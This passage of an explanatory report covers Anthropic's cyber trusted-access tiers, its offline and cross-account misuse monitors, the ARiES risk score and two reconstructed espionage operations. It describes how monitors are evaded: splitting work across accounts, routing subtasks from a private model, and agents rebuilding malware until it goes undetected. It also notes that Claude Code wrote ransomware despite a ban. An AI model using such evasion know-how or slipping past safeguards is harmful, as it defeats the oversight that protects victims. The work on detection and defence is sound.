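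| Tier | Who can apply | Permitted work | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, building detection tools, checking whether reported flaws are real | No default limit for organisations | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised penetration testing, imitating real attackers, developing exploits and offensive tools | 75 | Two weeks, but longer at present because of demand |
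| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and flight systems, research into the most severe techniques | 25 | None |

The checks get stricter with each tier. For Defense Access, an organisation must attest that its staff log in with a second proof of identity besides a password. For Red Team Access, it must also carry out background checks, control the devices its testers use and restrict their outgoing network connections. Anthropic and the US government jointly review each application for Specialized Access, and the applicant must explain what it can't do with Red Team Access.

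In every tier, Anthropic forbids mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion and election interference. It also forbids any request with a stated malicious intent, though few attackers will state one. The filters for other subjects, such as biology, remain in place.

Approval covers only an organisation's own code, products and infrastructure. This partly addresses the authorisation problem, because a company can normally give itself permission to attack its own servers. A firm that tests its clients' systems needs a second approval for each service it sells. Usually, the firm's staff operate Claude, and the client receives finished results without prompting the model.

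Members generally have to let Anthropic keep their prompts and Claude's replies to look for misuse. By default, people at Anthropic must also be able to review what its automated systems flag. The French trade publication LeMagIT described this in *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) as accepting closer surveillance in exchange for access without the filters.

As an exception, organisations already exempt from data retention for Fable or Mythos can use the CVP for internal work under zero data retention, which means Anthropic doesn't keep the exchanges. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control. Until then, Anthropic has less material to check the exempt members after the fact.

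### Three applicants

The first example is a bank with its own red team. The bank can use a current certificate, the security section of its annual report, or a paid bug bounty scheme that has run for at least a year to prove that it has a serious security programme. It names the team and its leader and gives the team's approximate size. It also supplies testers' professional certificates, public evidence of their work, or a redacted test report. If the bank qualifies for Defense Access, it gets that while Anthropic considers the rest of its request.

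The bank must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves every test in advance. Anthropic verifies the organisation, but it has to rely on the bank's word about individual tests. A team member who attacked another company would break the programme's rules, but the original approval would not prevent the attack.

Independent bug hunters have a harder time. They look for flaws in other people's software and report them, often through bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders for such reports. At the October launch, Claims Journal listed researchers "with a record of reported vulnerabilities" among those who could apply for Defense Access. Anthropic's December rules don't ask individuals for such a record. A newcomer with a passport, a paid plan and a plausible description of the work can apply, and the programme's internal-use rule expressly allows independent bug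 bounty research even though the software belongs to someone else.

Defense Access may still not be enough for the bug hunter. It lets them check that a flaw is real, but companies often want a working demonstration before they pay, and Anthropic reserves exploit development for Red Team Access. There is little difference between checking a flaw and developing an exploit for it. To get Red Team Access, the bug hunter would have to join or found a firm. A small testing firm without an accreditation or similar proof needs a year in business, at least two certified testers and evidence of recent client work, none of which a gifted beginner working alone has.

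The hardest case, from the September report, is a suspected ShinyHunters affiliate involved in the activity Anthropic tracks as GTG-50014. The affiliate claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the same person had broken into and extorted. The payments supposedly came through HackerOne, which runs bounty programs for other organizations. The affiliate also seems to have collected other people's bug reports to learn about targets.

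If the claim is true, the affiliate had a record of finding flaws and reporting them. A rule that required such a record would have let the affiliate in and kept honest beginners out. The prompts would be no better a guide, because the affiliate might have asked Claude the same questions about the same system whether confirming a flaw for a bounty report or preparing a break-in. The bounty scheme authorised the research and the report, but not the theft or the ransom demand that followed.

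Under the December rules, the identity check would probably be the main obstacle, because few criminals want to attach their own passport to an account they use for extortion, though they could use someone else's identity. Another group in the September report, GTG-50020, lured people to lookalike websites, had them complete a real identity check for another service, and then took over the verified session. An affiliate who passed the check as an individual would receive only Defense Access, which doesn't lift the blocks on penetration testing. Anthropic would then depend on the retained conversations to notice that the bug hunter was also stealing data.

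### Objections to the programme

At first, approval seemed easy to get and too generous. Anthropic approved Helton within days and warned that the exemption didn't cover ransomware, but Claude Code, using Opus 4.7, then wrote some. This was one person's experiment in the programme's first weeks, but it shows that, at least then, a ban that still applied to verified users didn't always work. Anthropic has since replaced the single level of access with tiers, each with its own safeguards.

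The opposite complaint is that the programme shuts out newcomers and people with unusual jobs. Anthropic has made some changes here. It aims to decide on Defense applications in two days, whereas the October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) set a target of seven business days for all applications. The developer who complained on the Cursor forum couldn't apply for an exemption through Cursor, but Anthropic now accepts applications through outside platforms that support the programme. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) also announced a $35 million fund for securing open-source software, which may help maintainers who lack a security team.

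Anthropic says applicants it turns away can keep using the general models and apply again after seven days. But some of its reasons for refusal have little to do with an applicant's honesty. In October it said it was more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. It also said it considers whether the legal environment in a member's country could force them to hand over access, which a trustworthy defender can't change by submitting a better application.

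A broader objection is that a private company now decides who may defend themselves with the best tools. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes selective access as a new source of power in the security industry, where talent, data and infrastructure used to matter most. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw a member's access at its sole discretion. Helton compares the CVP to the "know your customer" checks that banks use to identify clients, learn what is normal for them and watch the risky ones more closely. But American banks do this under laws that can make them liable for what criminals do with their accounts, while Anthropic writes its own rules for the CVP.

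Publishing its criteria has at least made Anthropic's decisions easier to predict. Anthropic conducts reviews for the highest tier jointly with the US government, so it isn't the only judge, though this may not reassure a power company in another country. Anthropic says it is working with the government to make more organisations eligible, including some abroad.

OpenAI also runs a trusted-access programme for security work, so defenders whom Anthropic rejects can apply there. Both companies reserve some of their models' hacking skills for selected defenders. Their general models may differ more in how often they block ordinary work. When Anthropic ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on FrontierBench, the model never triggered a safety classifier. That result favours OpenAI for users who do technical work outside security, but the test wasn't designed to show how either company treats penetration testers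 or attackers.

Finally, thieves have more reason to steal an account with fewer blocks. The September report describes groups that tried to reach restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted-access programmes. GTG-50020 tried more than a dozen routes to an unreleased Claude model, but all of them failed. Anthropic has responded with stronger login requirements, limits on long-lived keys and caps on the number of users in the two higher tiers. It also advises organisations to give each team only the access it needs. These measures make it harder for an outsider to take over a member's account, but they do little to stop a member who passed the checks honestly and later misuses the access.

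## Finding an operation from an account's pattern of use

Identity checks apply only to people who ask for extra access, and checks on individual requests can miss an attack whose steps each look harmless. To find the attackers these checks miss, Anthropic uses offline monitoring to review an account's activity over days or weeks.

*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) gives a simple example of why it is necessary to look at a pattern of use. A user who asks Claude to click a button on a website may be testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. A single click looks the same in both cases, so the fraud is visible only across many clicks.

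The same is true of hacking. Suppose an account's user asks Claude on Monday to list a company's public login pages, on Tuesday to write a script that checks whether some passwords work, and on Wednesday to sort a large export of customer records. An IT department might ask for any one of these, but it is much less likely to ask for all three, in that order, for a dozen companies it has no connection with. The activity is suspicious because of the number of targets and because each step uses the results of the one before, and a single request may show neither.

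### Summarising an account's activity

The simplest way to monitor an account is to run a classifier on every exchange and count how many it marks as harmful. Sumers and colleagues, who work on safeguards at Anthropic, describe two problems with this. The count misses harm that appears only when many actions are taken together, such as ten thousand clicks that each look harmless, and the classifier mostly finds the kinds of harm its developers trained it to find.

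Their alternative, hierarchical summarisation, has two stages. First, a language model summarises each exchange between the user and Claude, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, in a few hundred tokens. The summary records what the user wanted, what happened in the real world and details such as the language used. Hundreds of these summaries fit into a single prompt, so in the second stage the model reads them together and writes a report on the whole pattern, usually for one user. The report lists the kinds of activity and possible harms, and cites exchanges that support its conclusions.

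The model also assigns a level of harm, which Anthropic uses to decide which reports a person should read. The reviewer reads the report first and, if it seems to describe a violation, reads the exchanges it cites and a random sample of others. Anthropic can then warn or ban the user.

Anthropic's staff compared summaries of single exchanges with the originals and judged 96 per cent of the summaries accurate enough, and 98 per cent complete enough, to decide whether the exchange was harmful. They had no comparable figure for the reports on whole accounts, which involve more interpretation, though Sumers and colleagues found them highly reliable in practice. The system also flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, although these were not on its list of harms.

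These results come from Claude's "computer use" feature, which lets it click and type on a screen. The worst real misuse the researchers had found there was advertising spam. Anthropic was extending the method to hacking at the time, but it may be less accurate there because a skilled intruder is harder to recognise than a spammer.

Clio, the other technique Anthropic named in its March 2025 report, groups similar conversations from many users. It can show that a new kind of activity is spreading, while hierarchical summarisation examines individual users in depth.

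### From a flag to an investigator

By default, Anthropic's staff can't read stored conversations with its most capable models. An automated flag can open a conversation to a small group of approved reviewers, and the system logs each time they look, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. Anthropic also has milder responses than a ban. Before it launched computer use, it built an option to switch the tool off for accounts that showed signs of misuse.

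Outside tips can also start an investigation, as in the Central African and Kenyan propaganda cases. After the Central African case, Anthropic used the behaviour it had found to build automated detectors that could flag later operations of the same kind without a tip.

Anthropic says less about its use of account details. It reports that people behind influence operations used foreign phone numbers, switched between accounts and hid their network addresses. Investigators almost certainly learned this from sign-up and connection records, so they probably use the same records to link accounts in hacking cases. They may also use payment records, since two accounts that pay with the same card probably belong to the same person or group, but Anthropic doesn't mention payment records in its descriptions of the hacking cases.

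It is also unclear how much suspicious activity leads an investigator to open a case. Simple arithmetic shows that Anthropic has a good reason to be selective.

### Why most flags can be false alarms

A hypothetical service has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 100 belong to attackers. Its detector, which is probably better than any real one, flags 99 per cent of the attackers and only 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It still flags about ten innocent accounts for every malicious one, because there are so many more innocent accounts.

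| Stage | Malicious accounts | Innocent accounts | Malicious share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| Flagged by the detector | 99 | about 1,000 | 9% |
| Still flagged after a second check | about 94 | about 10 | 90% |

In general, the share of flagged accounts that are malicious is

πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of all accounts that are malicious, s is the share of malicious accounts the detector catches, and f is the share of innocent accounts it flags by mistake. When π is tiny, even a small f produces more false flags than true ones.

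The second check in the table keeps 95 per cent of the true flags and 1 per cent of the false ones. With it, Anthropic could investigate about 104 accounts instead of 1,099, but would miss five more attackers.

This works only if the second check makes different mistakes from the first. If the detector flags security testers because their commands resemble an attacker's, a second model that reads the same commands will often make the same error. If it kept half of the false flags instead of 1 per cent, about 500 innocent accounts would remain, and only 16 per cent of the accounts still flagged would be malicious. A different kind of evidence, such as a victim's report or proof of who owns the targeted server, is more useful than another reading of the conversation.

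### A year of banned accounts

The most detailed public data on the hackers Anthropic has caught comes from Guru and colleagues' June 2026 study, which maps the hackers' activity onto MITRE ATT&CK. The study covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for hacking-related violations between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and the Threat Intelligence team identified the accounts.

The 832 accounts are only some of those Anthropic banned for hacking that year. The researchers chose the ones with enough detail to identify the attackers' techniques. They summarized each account's activity, extracted the techniques from the summary and matched them to ATT&CK. This gave 13,873 observations of 482 techniques, covering all 14 "tactics", the broad goals into which ATT&CK divides an attack.

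Because of this selection, the results describe attackers whom Anthropic caught and understood fairly well. Someone who asked Claude for one piece of malware and left would be less likely to appear in them.

| What the account used Claude for | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Avoiding defences, by any method | 84.4% |
| Writing malware | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from compromised machines | 55.9% |
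| Disabling or weakening security tools | about 55% |
| Lateral movement | 6.5% |

Most of these people used Claude to prepare attacks, and far fewer used it to move around inside a victim's network. The pattern changed somewhat during the year. Between the first and second six months, searching for user accounts inside compromised systems rose by 8.9 per cent and automated copying of data rose by 6.2 per cent. Phishing fell by 8.6 per cent, and the category that includes malware development fell by 12 per cent.

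Risk ratings changed more. The researchers rated 33 per cent of the attackers as medium risk or higher in the first half of the year and 56 per cent in the second.

Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of this rise. Anthropic may have started to catch dangerous attackers it would previously have missed. Its investigators may also have learned to uncover more of what each person did, which could raise their score even if attackers' behaviour hadn't changed. The researchers argue that behaviour did change, citing the shift towards work inside networks. That shift supports their view, but it was observed in the same accounts, so better detection could explain it too. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter summary of the study, more cautiously describes the evidence as "consistent with" AI making attackers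 more dangerous.

The percentages also don't measure the number of attackers. The study's first key finding is that more people are using AI for hacking, but the share of risky accounts among those banned can rise even if that number stays the same or falls.

### How Anthropic scores risk

The ratings come from the AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES), which Anthropic developed to measure how dangerous an actor's use of AI is. The score runs from 0 to 100 and has three parts.

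| Part | Points | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | How clear the malicious intent is, technical skill, threat intelligence about the actor, attempts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | How much the model can help with the requested harm, and how risky the interface is |
| Impact | 0–30 | Actual or possible consequences, as judged by safety classifiers and investigators |

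"Vulnerability" here means Claude's potential for misuse, not a flaw in the victim's software. The API and coding agents such as Claude Code score highest for interface risk because they can automate an attack.

Anthropic scores security risk by adding threat, vulnerability and impact. Traditional formulas multiply them, so the result is zero if any of the three is zero. Guru and colleagues give the example of a beginner who, while experimenting with a coding agent, accidentally creates an exploit that could spread from machine to machine. Because the beginner has no malicious intent, multiplying would give a score of zero. Adding still gives the case a substantial score, and Anthropic can look for a way to prevent the next one. The disadvantage is that the score measures how concerning a case is and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

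Lateral movement was the strongest marker of a high risk score. The 54 people who used Claude for it averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. Stealing stored passwords from a machine and installing hidden access on a web server were also several times more common among the highest-risk attackers than in the whole group. Nearly everyone tried to avoid detection, so doing so was of little use in judging an attacker's risk.

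Technical skill and the number of techniques used, two traditional clues, were weak predictors of the score. Skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, and the number of techniques had a correlation of 0.27 with the score, so each accounts for less than a tenth of the variation. The number of techniques was also a poor guide to skill, since the least skilled attackers used about 16 on average and the most skilled about 20, according to Anthropic.

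These figures may understate how much skill matters. Claude graded each person's skill from their prompts and tool use, and errors in those grades would weaken the correlation. The group also included only people whom Anthropic had banned for malicious activity and could describe in detail. Skill might predict risk better in a group that also included beginners who left too little evidence to study.

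### Is the score circular?

The ARiES score includes skill, so comparing skill with the full score would partly compare skill with itself. Guru and colleagues therefore removed skill from the score before calculating the correlation. They also ranked all 832 attackers with and without the skill points. The top six stayed in the same order, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.96. The high scores therefore don't depend much on Claude's judgement of skill.

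The study reports this test only for skill, but the choice of interface raises a similar problem. The researchers found no statistically distinguishable difference in risk between people who used only the chat, only the API or only coding agents, and concluded that the interface is unrelated to how risky someone is. Yet the score gives extra points for using the API and coding agents. If the totals are still about equal, either the extra points are too few to matter, or chat users were more dangerous in other respects and the interface points hid the difference. Removing those points and comparing the groups again would show which explanation is right. Since 80 per cent of the attackers used Claude Code, the study also had relatively few others to compare them with.

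The finding about lateral movement could be partly circular too. Anthropic's safety classifiers contribute to the impact points, and they were presumably trained to rate moving through a victim's network as serious. Attackers who move this way would then get higher scores, whatever harm they caused. Guru and colleagues write that lateral movement is among the activities with the highest "risk weight in our scoring".

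Anthropic has also used the results to update its classifiers to catch more of the techniques associated with high scores. If it scores the next group of attackers with the updated classifiers, those techniques could look even more dangerous simply because the classifiers are more sensitive to them.

ARiES can still help a company decide which of a thousand accounts to investigate first, because an attacker inside a network is closer to doing damage than one who is still writing malware. But to show that the score measures danger, Anthropic would have to compare it with something it didn't use to calculate the score, such as losses that victims later confirmed.

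### Signs of an agent at work

GTG-1002, the group behind the espionage campaign of November 2025, received the maximum score of 100. It used 30 techniques, nearly twice the median of 16, across 13 of ATT&CK's 14 tactics. But dozens of medium-risk attackers used about as many techniques, and several low-risk ones used more. An analyst looking only at a list of techniques would not have identified GTG-1002 as the most dangerous group in the study.

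The operation stood out for how it combined the techniques. The group connected Claude Code to ordinary security tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to give a model access to outside software. Claude could then go from a scan to the next target, or from a stolen key to another system, without waiting for a person. ATT&CK has a code for each of these actions, but none for an AI system deciding to go from one to the next.

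Guru and colleagues therefore write that Anthropic is developing signals for three kinds of behaviour: carrying out many steps autonomously, deciding where to go next inside a network, and using external tools through MCP and similar connections. They don't explain how the signals work. A detector could plausibly count the commands an agent runs between messages from a person, or check whether a password found in one step appears in a later command against a different machine.

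Honest programmers also let agents run for hours and connect them to dozens of tools. Flagging every long unattended session would produce many false alarms, as in the example above. A detector would have to combine these signals with evidence about the work itself, such as whether the agent is repairing the user's own website or testing passwords on someone else's.

Anthropic expects scaffolding to remain a good marker of dangerous attackers for longer than any particular technique, because a growing number of people use AI inside networks. This is plausible, but the study offers little direct evidence. The researchers counted techniques for all 832 accounts but had no equivalent measure of scaffolding, so the argument relies heavily on GTG-1002. The September report adds some support, describing agents that collected material on a schedule for GTG-10007 and scheduled jobs that renewed stolen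 access for GTG-20006. But a signal for autonomy would miss the serious break-ins in which a person directed every step.

### Operations spread over many accounts

A report on a single account isn't enough to find an operation if the attacker divides the work among several accounts. In 2025 and 2026, researchers tested monitors that look for related activity across conversations and users. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes an early version that helped but still missed many attacks split into smaller requests.

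*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that works as requests arrive. It scores each conversation for suspiciousness, converts it into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups it with similar conversations from other accounts. If several moderately suspicious conversations collect in one group, a language model reads them together and decides whether they belong to one attack. The monitor compares each new conversation only with the centre of each group, because comparing it with every earlier conversation would take too long. It adds almost no delay to about 99 per cent of requests.

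The researchers hid attacks on practice targets among harmless conversations, then measured how many attacks each monitor caught and how many harmless conversations it blocked.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
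| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

Looking across accounts helped in both settings, but Brown and colleagues found that the advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows. A real service has far more of that traffic than either setting did. With a false-alarm rate of 1.47 per cent, blocking would also interrupt 14,700 of every million harmless conversations. A company could more easily use such a monitor to choose accounts for closer review than to block people automatically.

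Six testers who could see how the monitor worked attacked it for two months. They found ways to make related tasks look unrelated. The researchers improved the system in response but don't claim to have solved the problem. An unexpected benefit of the exercise was that the monitor also caught people trying to jailbreak a model, because they often reuse variations of the same attempt under different accounts.

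The content of conversations isn't always enough to connect accounts. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a provider that can't tell which accounts belong to the same person needs further evidence, such as reliable identity checks. This is one reason sign-up and payment records could matter as much as the conversations.

A monitor can also identify an attack too late to stop it. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested 17 versions of a monitor on about 6,200 simulated conversations with agents. They counted a warning as timely only if it came after the agent first committed to something harmful and no later than the action that achieved the attacker's goal. In one example, the agent drafts a phishing email at message 14 and sends the stolen data to the attacker at message 68.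 A warning at message 71 correctly identifies the attack but comes too late to stop the data from being sent.

The researchers' own monitors were good at distinguishing harmful conversations from harmless ones. For tasks split into smaller requests, they scored the harmful conversation above the harmless one in about 95 per cent of possible pairs. But all 17 versions were poor at raising the alarm at the right time. Pramod and colleagues allowed up to 10 per cent false alarms when they measured how many attacks a monitor caught. On the imaginary service with a million accounts, a 10 per cent rate would flag about 100,000 innocent people.

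A late warning can't recover stolen data, but it can still lead to an account ban, help a victim close the attacker's way in, and give investigators something to search for elsewhere.

### What monitoring can't see

Offline monitoring needs stored conversations, which Anthropic doesn't have for customers with zero data retention (ZDR). Banks, hospitals and law firms want ZDR because they handle confidential information.

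With zero data retention (ZDR), Claude can still refuse requests, and classifiers still check them as they arrive. If a classifier flags a Claude Code session for a violation, Anthropic may keep the session for up to two years. But Anthropic doesn't keep unflagged sessions, which can include steps that look harmless individually but might have revealed an attack when viewed together.

Anthropic restricted zero data retention (ZDR) when it launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. To use these models, customers had to let Anthropic store their prompts and answers for 30 days. Anthropic explained that espionage and extortion campaigns become visible only when its classifiers can examine many requests together.

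Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists only versions of Fable and Mythos, so eligible companies can still get zero data retention (ZDR) for the models used in the September hacking cases. Anthropic stores conversations from its ordinary consumer plans, and an attacker would struggle to get ZDR directly because, according to *API and data retention*, Anthropic's staff have to enable it for each organisation. But the attacker could steal an API key from a company that has ZDR.

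Anthropic automatically deletes the data after thirty days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. If an operation lasts three months and the first flag comes at the end, Anthropic may have only the last month to examine.

Customers resisted the requirement. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that companies in regulated industries couldn't use the models and that Microsoft restricted them internally. In September, Anthropic responded by temporarily allowing eligible customers to use Fable with ZDR and announcing a replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. OpenAI had announced a similar system in August.

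Under the new arrangement, customers can keep the stored activity in cloud systems they control. Anthropic's software searches a recent period of it for attempts to build cyberweapons, signs of stolen credentials and other serious misuse. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that customers can also have any warnings sent only to their own staff, with no human review by Anthropic.

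This could work well when an outsider steals a bank's key, because the bank knows what work its employees should be doing. It would help less if the culprit works for the customer or the customer ignores the warning. Anthropic's investigators may also find it harder to connect similar attacks on different companies if they can't read the conversations.

Even with full access to the conversations on Claude, Anthropic can't see what an attacker does with other companies' models. The hacktivist GTG-50029, for example, built agents that checked findings from several models. Brown and colleagues tested a more extreme division of labour. A freely downloadable model solved none of a set of difficult hacking exercises alone, but it solved between 37 and 40 per cent when it could hand small parts of the work to the stronger GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2's provider would have seen only those parts, because the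 plan existed in a model that an attacker could run privately.

Anthropic also cannot see whether a person who requests a program in the chat later runs it on another computer. Investigators need evidence from victims or other companies to find out, so the impact part of ARiES has to include possible harm as well as harm that Anthropic can confirm.

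## Reconstructing an operation: the two espionage cases

After monitoring turns up a suspicious account, an investigator has to work out what the person behind it was doing, how far they got and who they were. The September report's two espionage cases, GTG-20006 and GTG-10007, show how much of this an investigator can learn from a coding agent's records. Microsoft also investigated part of the GTG-20006 operation from the victims' side, so outsiders can check some of Anthropic's findings.

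### Why coding agents leave detailed records

A language model doesn't retain information from earlier sessions by itself, so the program that runs an agent has to send it the goal, instructions, notes from earlier work and the output of each command. If the agent scans a ministry's servers, the results go to Anthropic so that Claude can choose the next step. If the agent sorts a stolen mailbox, some of the emails also go to Anthropic.

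Investigators working on a victim's network can see that someone logged in and copied files, but they often have to guess why. Anthropic can read the operator's instructions to Claude, including plans for attacks that failed or never started.

These records can also be misleading. Claude gave the GTG-1002 operators passwords that didn't work, so an investigator who trusted its summaries would have counted break-ins that never happened. Command output is better evidence because it comes from the systems the agent was working on.

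The records also cover only the work done with Claude. Anthropic writes in its chapter on influence operations that it loses sight of operations once they go live. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese influence operator who used more than one model.

### GTG-20006: spying on Ukraine and its supporters

Anthropic identified more than 20 organisations that GTG-20006 had attacked, scouted or included in its plans. They included ministries, intelligence bodies, embassies, think tanks and defence companies, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The figure must be a minimum, because the group scanned systems at more than two dozen Ukrainian government organisations alone. The figure also includes attempts as well as successful break-ins.

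The group mostly got in through device code phishing, which abuses a sign-in method meant for devices where a normal login is impractical. The attacker starts to sign in and receives a short code, then tricks the victim into entering it on the real sign-in page, which approves the attacker's session. In one such campaign, the group took email from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office and a military education institute.

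It also broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels. It used administrators' credentials to change the records that translate website names into network addresses, which sent guests' traffic to its own servers. It could then show guests fake prompts that led them to install malware. The group combined data from guests' devices with the hotels' guest records to look for people connected with Ukraine, such as officials and drone manufacturers.

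Drones were a recurring interest. The group exported the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system. It spent several days taking the system apart and worked out its design, parts list and suppliers, and details of an unannounced product. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, writes that the group used Claude for this analysis. Anthropic doesn't say so directly, but much of the work probably went through Claude, because it's otherwise hard to explain how Anthropic knew what the spies had learned and how long they took.

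One of the largest thefts had no obvious connection to Ukraine. The group used stolen credentials to enter the network of a North African government technology authority, took over its central account server, and copied more than 300,000 national identity records and registry data on more than half a million companies.

### Malware that agents rebuilt

Many security products recognise malware by features it shares with previously seen files. When defenders add a new detection rule, spies normally have to stop and rewrite their tools. GTG-20006 gave this job to agents, which monitored whether security products had detected the group's malware. If one had, the agents modified, rebuilt and rechecked the malware until it went undetected. The new version then went onto temporary servers, ready for use in attacks.

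Anthropic concludes that AI has "inverted the cost back onto defenders", but adds that attackers can outpace new detections "at least in theory". It doesn't say how often the agents rebuilt the malware, how long each rebuild took or how long each version escaped detection. The case is therefore good evidence that a spy group automated the work, but weaker evidence that the group stayed ahead of defenders. Rebuilding malware also helps less against security products that monitor a program's behavior, because rewritten password-stealing malware still has to collect passwords.

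In the phishing work, agents researched and registered web addresses, set up servers, sent the emails and watched for successful break-ins. The human operator stepped in mainly to refine the skills, or instruction files, for these tasks. Scheduled jobs renewed stolen access tokens and copied victims' cloud files with nobody involved.

People were more closely involved in the intrusions. Claude ran commands on victims' systems, collected credentials and moved through networks under the operators' direction, and a person chose each target.

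### How Anthropic linked the group to Midnight Blizzard

Anthropic describes its attribution as "consistent with public reporting linking the actor to Midnight Blizzard". MITRE also lists that group as APT29 and Cozy Bear. The American and British governments used those names in 2021 when they blamed Russia's SVR for the SolarWinds compromise, a major espionage campaign.

Anthropic gives little of its own evidence. One operator spoke Russian and used an online handle that Anthropic publishes, and their methods and targets were consistent with Russian state espionage. Anthropic does not say how confident it is, whereas it had "high confidence" that GTG-1002 was a Chinese state-sponsored group.

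Taken literally, "consistent with" is a modest claim, because the same evidence may also fit other groups. A Russian speaker who spies on Ukrainian officials and drone makers could work for any of several Russian agencies or for a contractor.

The hotel campaign shows how hard it is to choose between them. The security company ReliaQuest described the campaign on 23 July 2026, eight days before Microsoft did. Its researchers Capraro, Vaughn and colleagues wrote in *DNS Poisoning Tactics Expand to Hospitality Wi-Fi* that the methods resembled those of APT28, which belongs to Russian military intelligence, a separate service from the SVR. They declined to attribute the campaign to APT28 because they had found only similar methods, and no shared servers, shared code or operator mistakes that connected the group to it.

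Microsoft (2026) noticed the same resemblance but attributed the campaign to Storm-2945, its name for a sub-group of Midnight Blizzard. It cited the way the attackers copied email, their approaches to victims through messaging apps, their choice of victims, and technical similarities to another Midnight Blizzard sub-group. It added that Midnight Blizzard had used device code phishing since August 2024. This is stronger evidence than a single shared technique, but Microsoft doesn't publish enough of the comparison for others to repeat it.

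The evidence for a Russian state connection is therefore fairly good, but the link to the SVR depends mostly on Microsoft. Press coverage often blurred this difference. The Hacker News' *Claude Used to Automate Exploitation and Data Theft Across Multiple Victims* (2026) calls GTG-20006 "Russian state-sponsored" and describes overlaps with Midnight Blizzard. Kitson's *Russian hackers used Claude AI to automate cyberattacks on Europe and Ukraine* (2026) treats the two as the same group. Anthropic isn't entirely consistent either. Elsewhere in the cyber chapter, it refers without qualification to "a state espionage operator", apparently meaning GTG-20006.

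### What Microsoft confirms

Microsoft called the hotel campaign CaptiveCrunch, after captive portals, the pages where people log in to public Wi-Fi. Microsoft's findings support the hotel part of Anthropic's account well but do not address much of the rest.

| Anthropic's account of GTG-20006 | Microsoft's account of CaptiveCrunch |
|---|---|
| The group redirected the traffic of hotel guests | Confirms this, and found affected networks in several countries |
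| It got in through at least three Wi-Fi companies, using administrators' credentials | Had not established how the attackers got in, but suspected access to services shared by many venues |
| It prepared malware for Windows, Android and iOS | Confirms the Windows malware, saw signs of an Android version and doesn't mention iOS |
| It used device code phishing | Confirms this |
| AI agents did much of the work and rebuilt detected malware | Found that AI supported a "significant portion" of the operations, but doesn't name Claude or describe automatic rebuilding |
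| It stole drone technology and North African identity records, and took over WhatsApp accounts | Doesn't mention any of these |

Some smaller details also match. The main Windows program Microsoft found was disguised as a cloud synchronisation service, and Anthropic's list of the group's malware includes a program with almost the same name. Microsoft also saw the attackers revise that program rapidly. In a separate password-stealing script, it found comments that referred to particular Microsoft detections and explained how the code avoided them. Microsoft thought AI might have helped write the script. This fits Anthropic's description of agents reworking malware after each detection, although a careful human programmer could have left the same comments.

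The two companies' accounts aren't fully independent, because Anthropic helped with Microsoft's investigation. But Microsoft also had its own evidence from analysing the malware and the redirected traffic.

Anthropic's records help show what the attackers wanted, which was hard to tell from the affected networks. Capraro and colleagues saw affected travellers from banks, law firms, healthcare and retail, and concluded that the attackers were targeting business travellers in general. Anthropic found that the attackers were particularly interested in people connected with Ukraine. Both findings can be true, because a hijacked hotel network exposes every guest who uses it and the attackers can decide afterwards whom to pursue.

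Anthropic is the only source for the other thefts. The Insider's *Russia-linked hackers used Claude agents to target Ukraine* (2026) cites the WhatsApp takeovers as an example of what Anthropic added to the public account. The group targeted at least two former senior Ukrainian officials this way, hiding read receipts so that victims wouldn't notice someone else reading their messages. It also exploited flaws in camera-streaming services to watch live video. Anthropic published indicators of compromise, technical traces that defenders can look for on their own networks, so other victims may eventually be able to confirm more of its account.

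### GTG-10007: a team in Changsha

Anthropic describes GTG-10007 as a team of Chinese-speaking operators who probably lived in Changsha, in Hunan province. It identified two of them as undergraduates in a school of computer and communication engineering at a university in Hunan. One had interned at Sangfor, a Chinese security company, and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another, QiAnXin. Anthropic doesn't suggest that either company was involved in the operation.

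Anthropic calls the operation espionage and writes that the team collected material "aligned with state intelligence priorities", but it doesn't claim that the Chinese state employed or directed the team.

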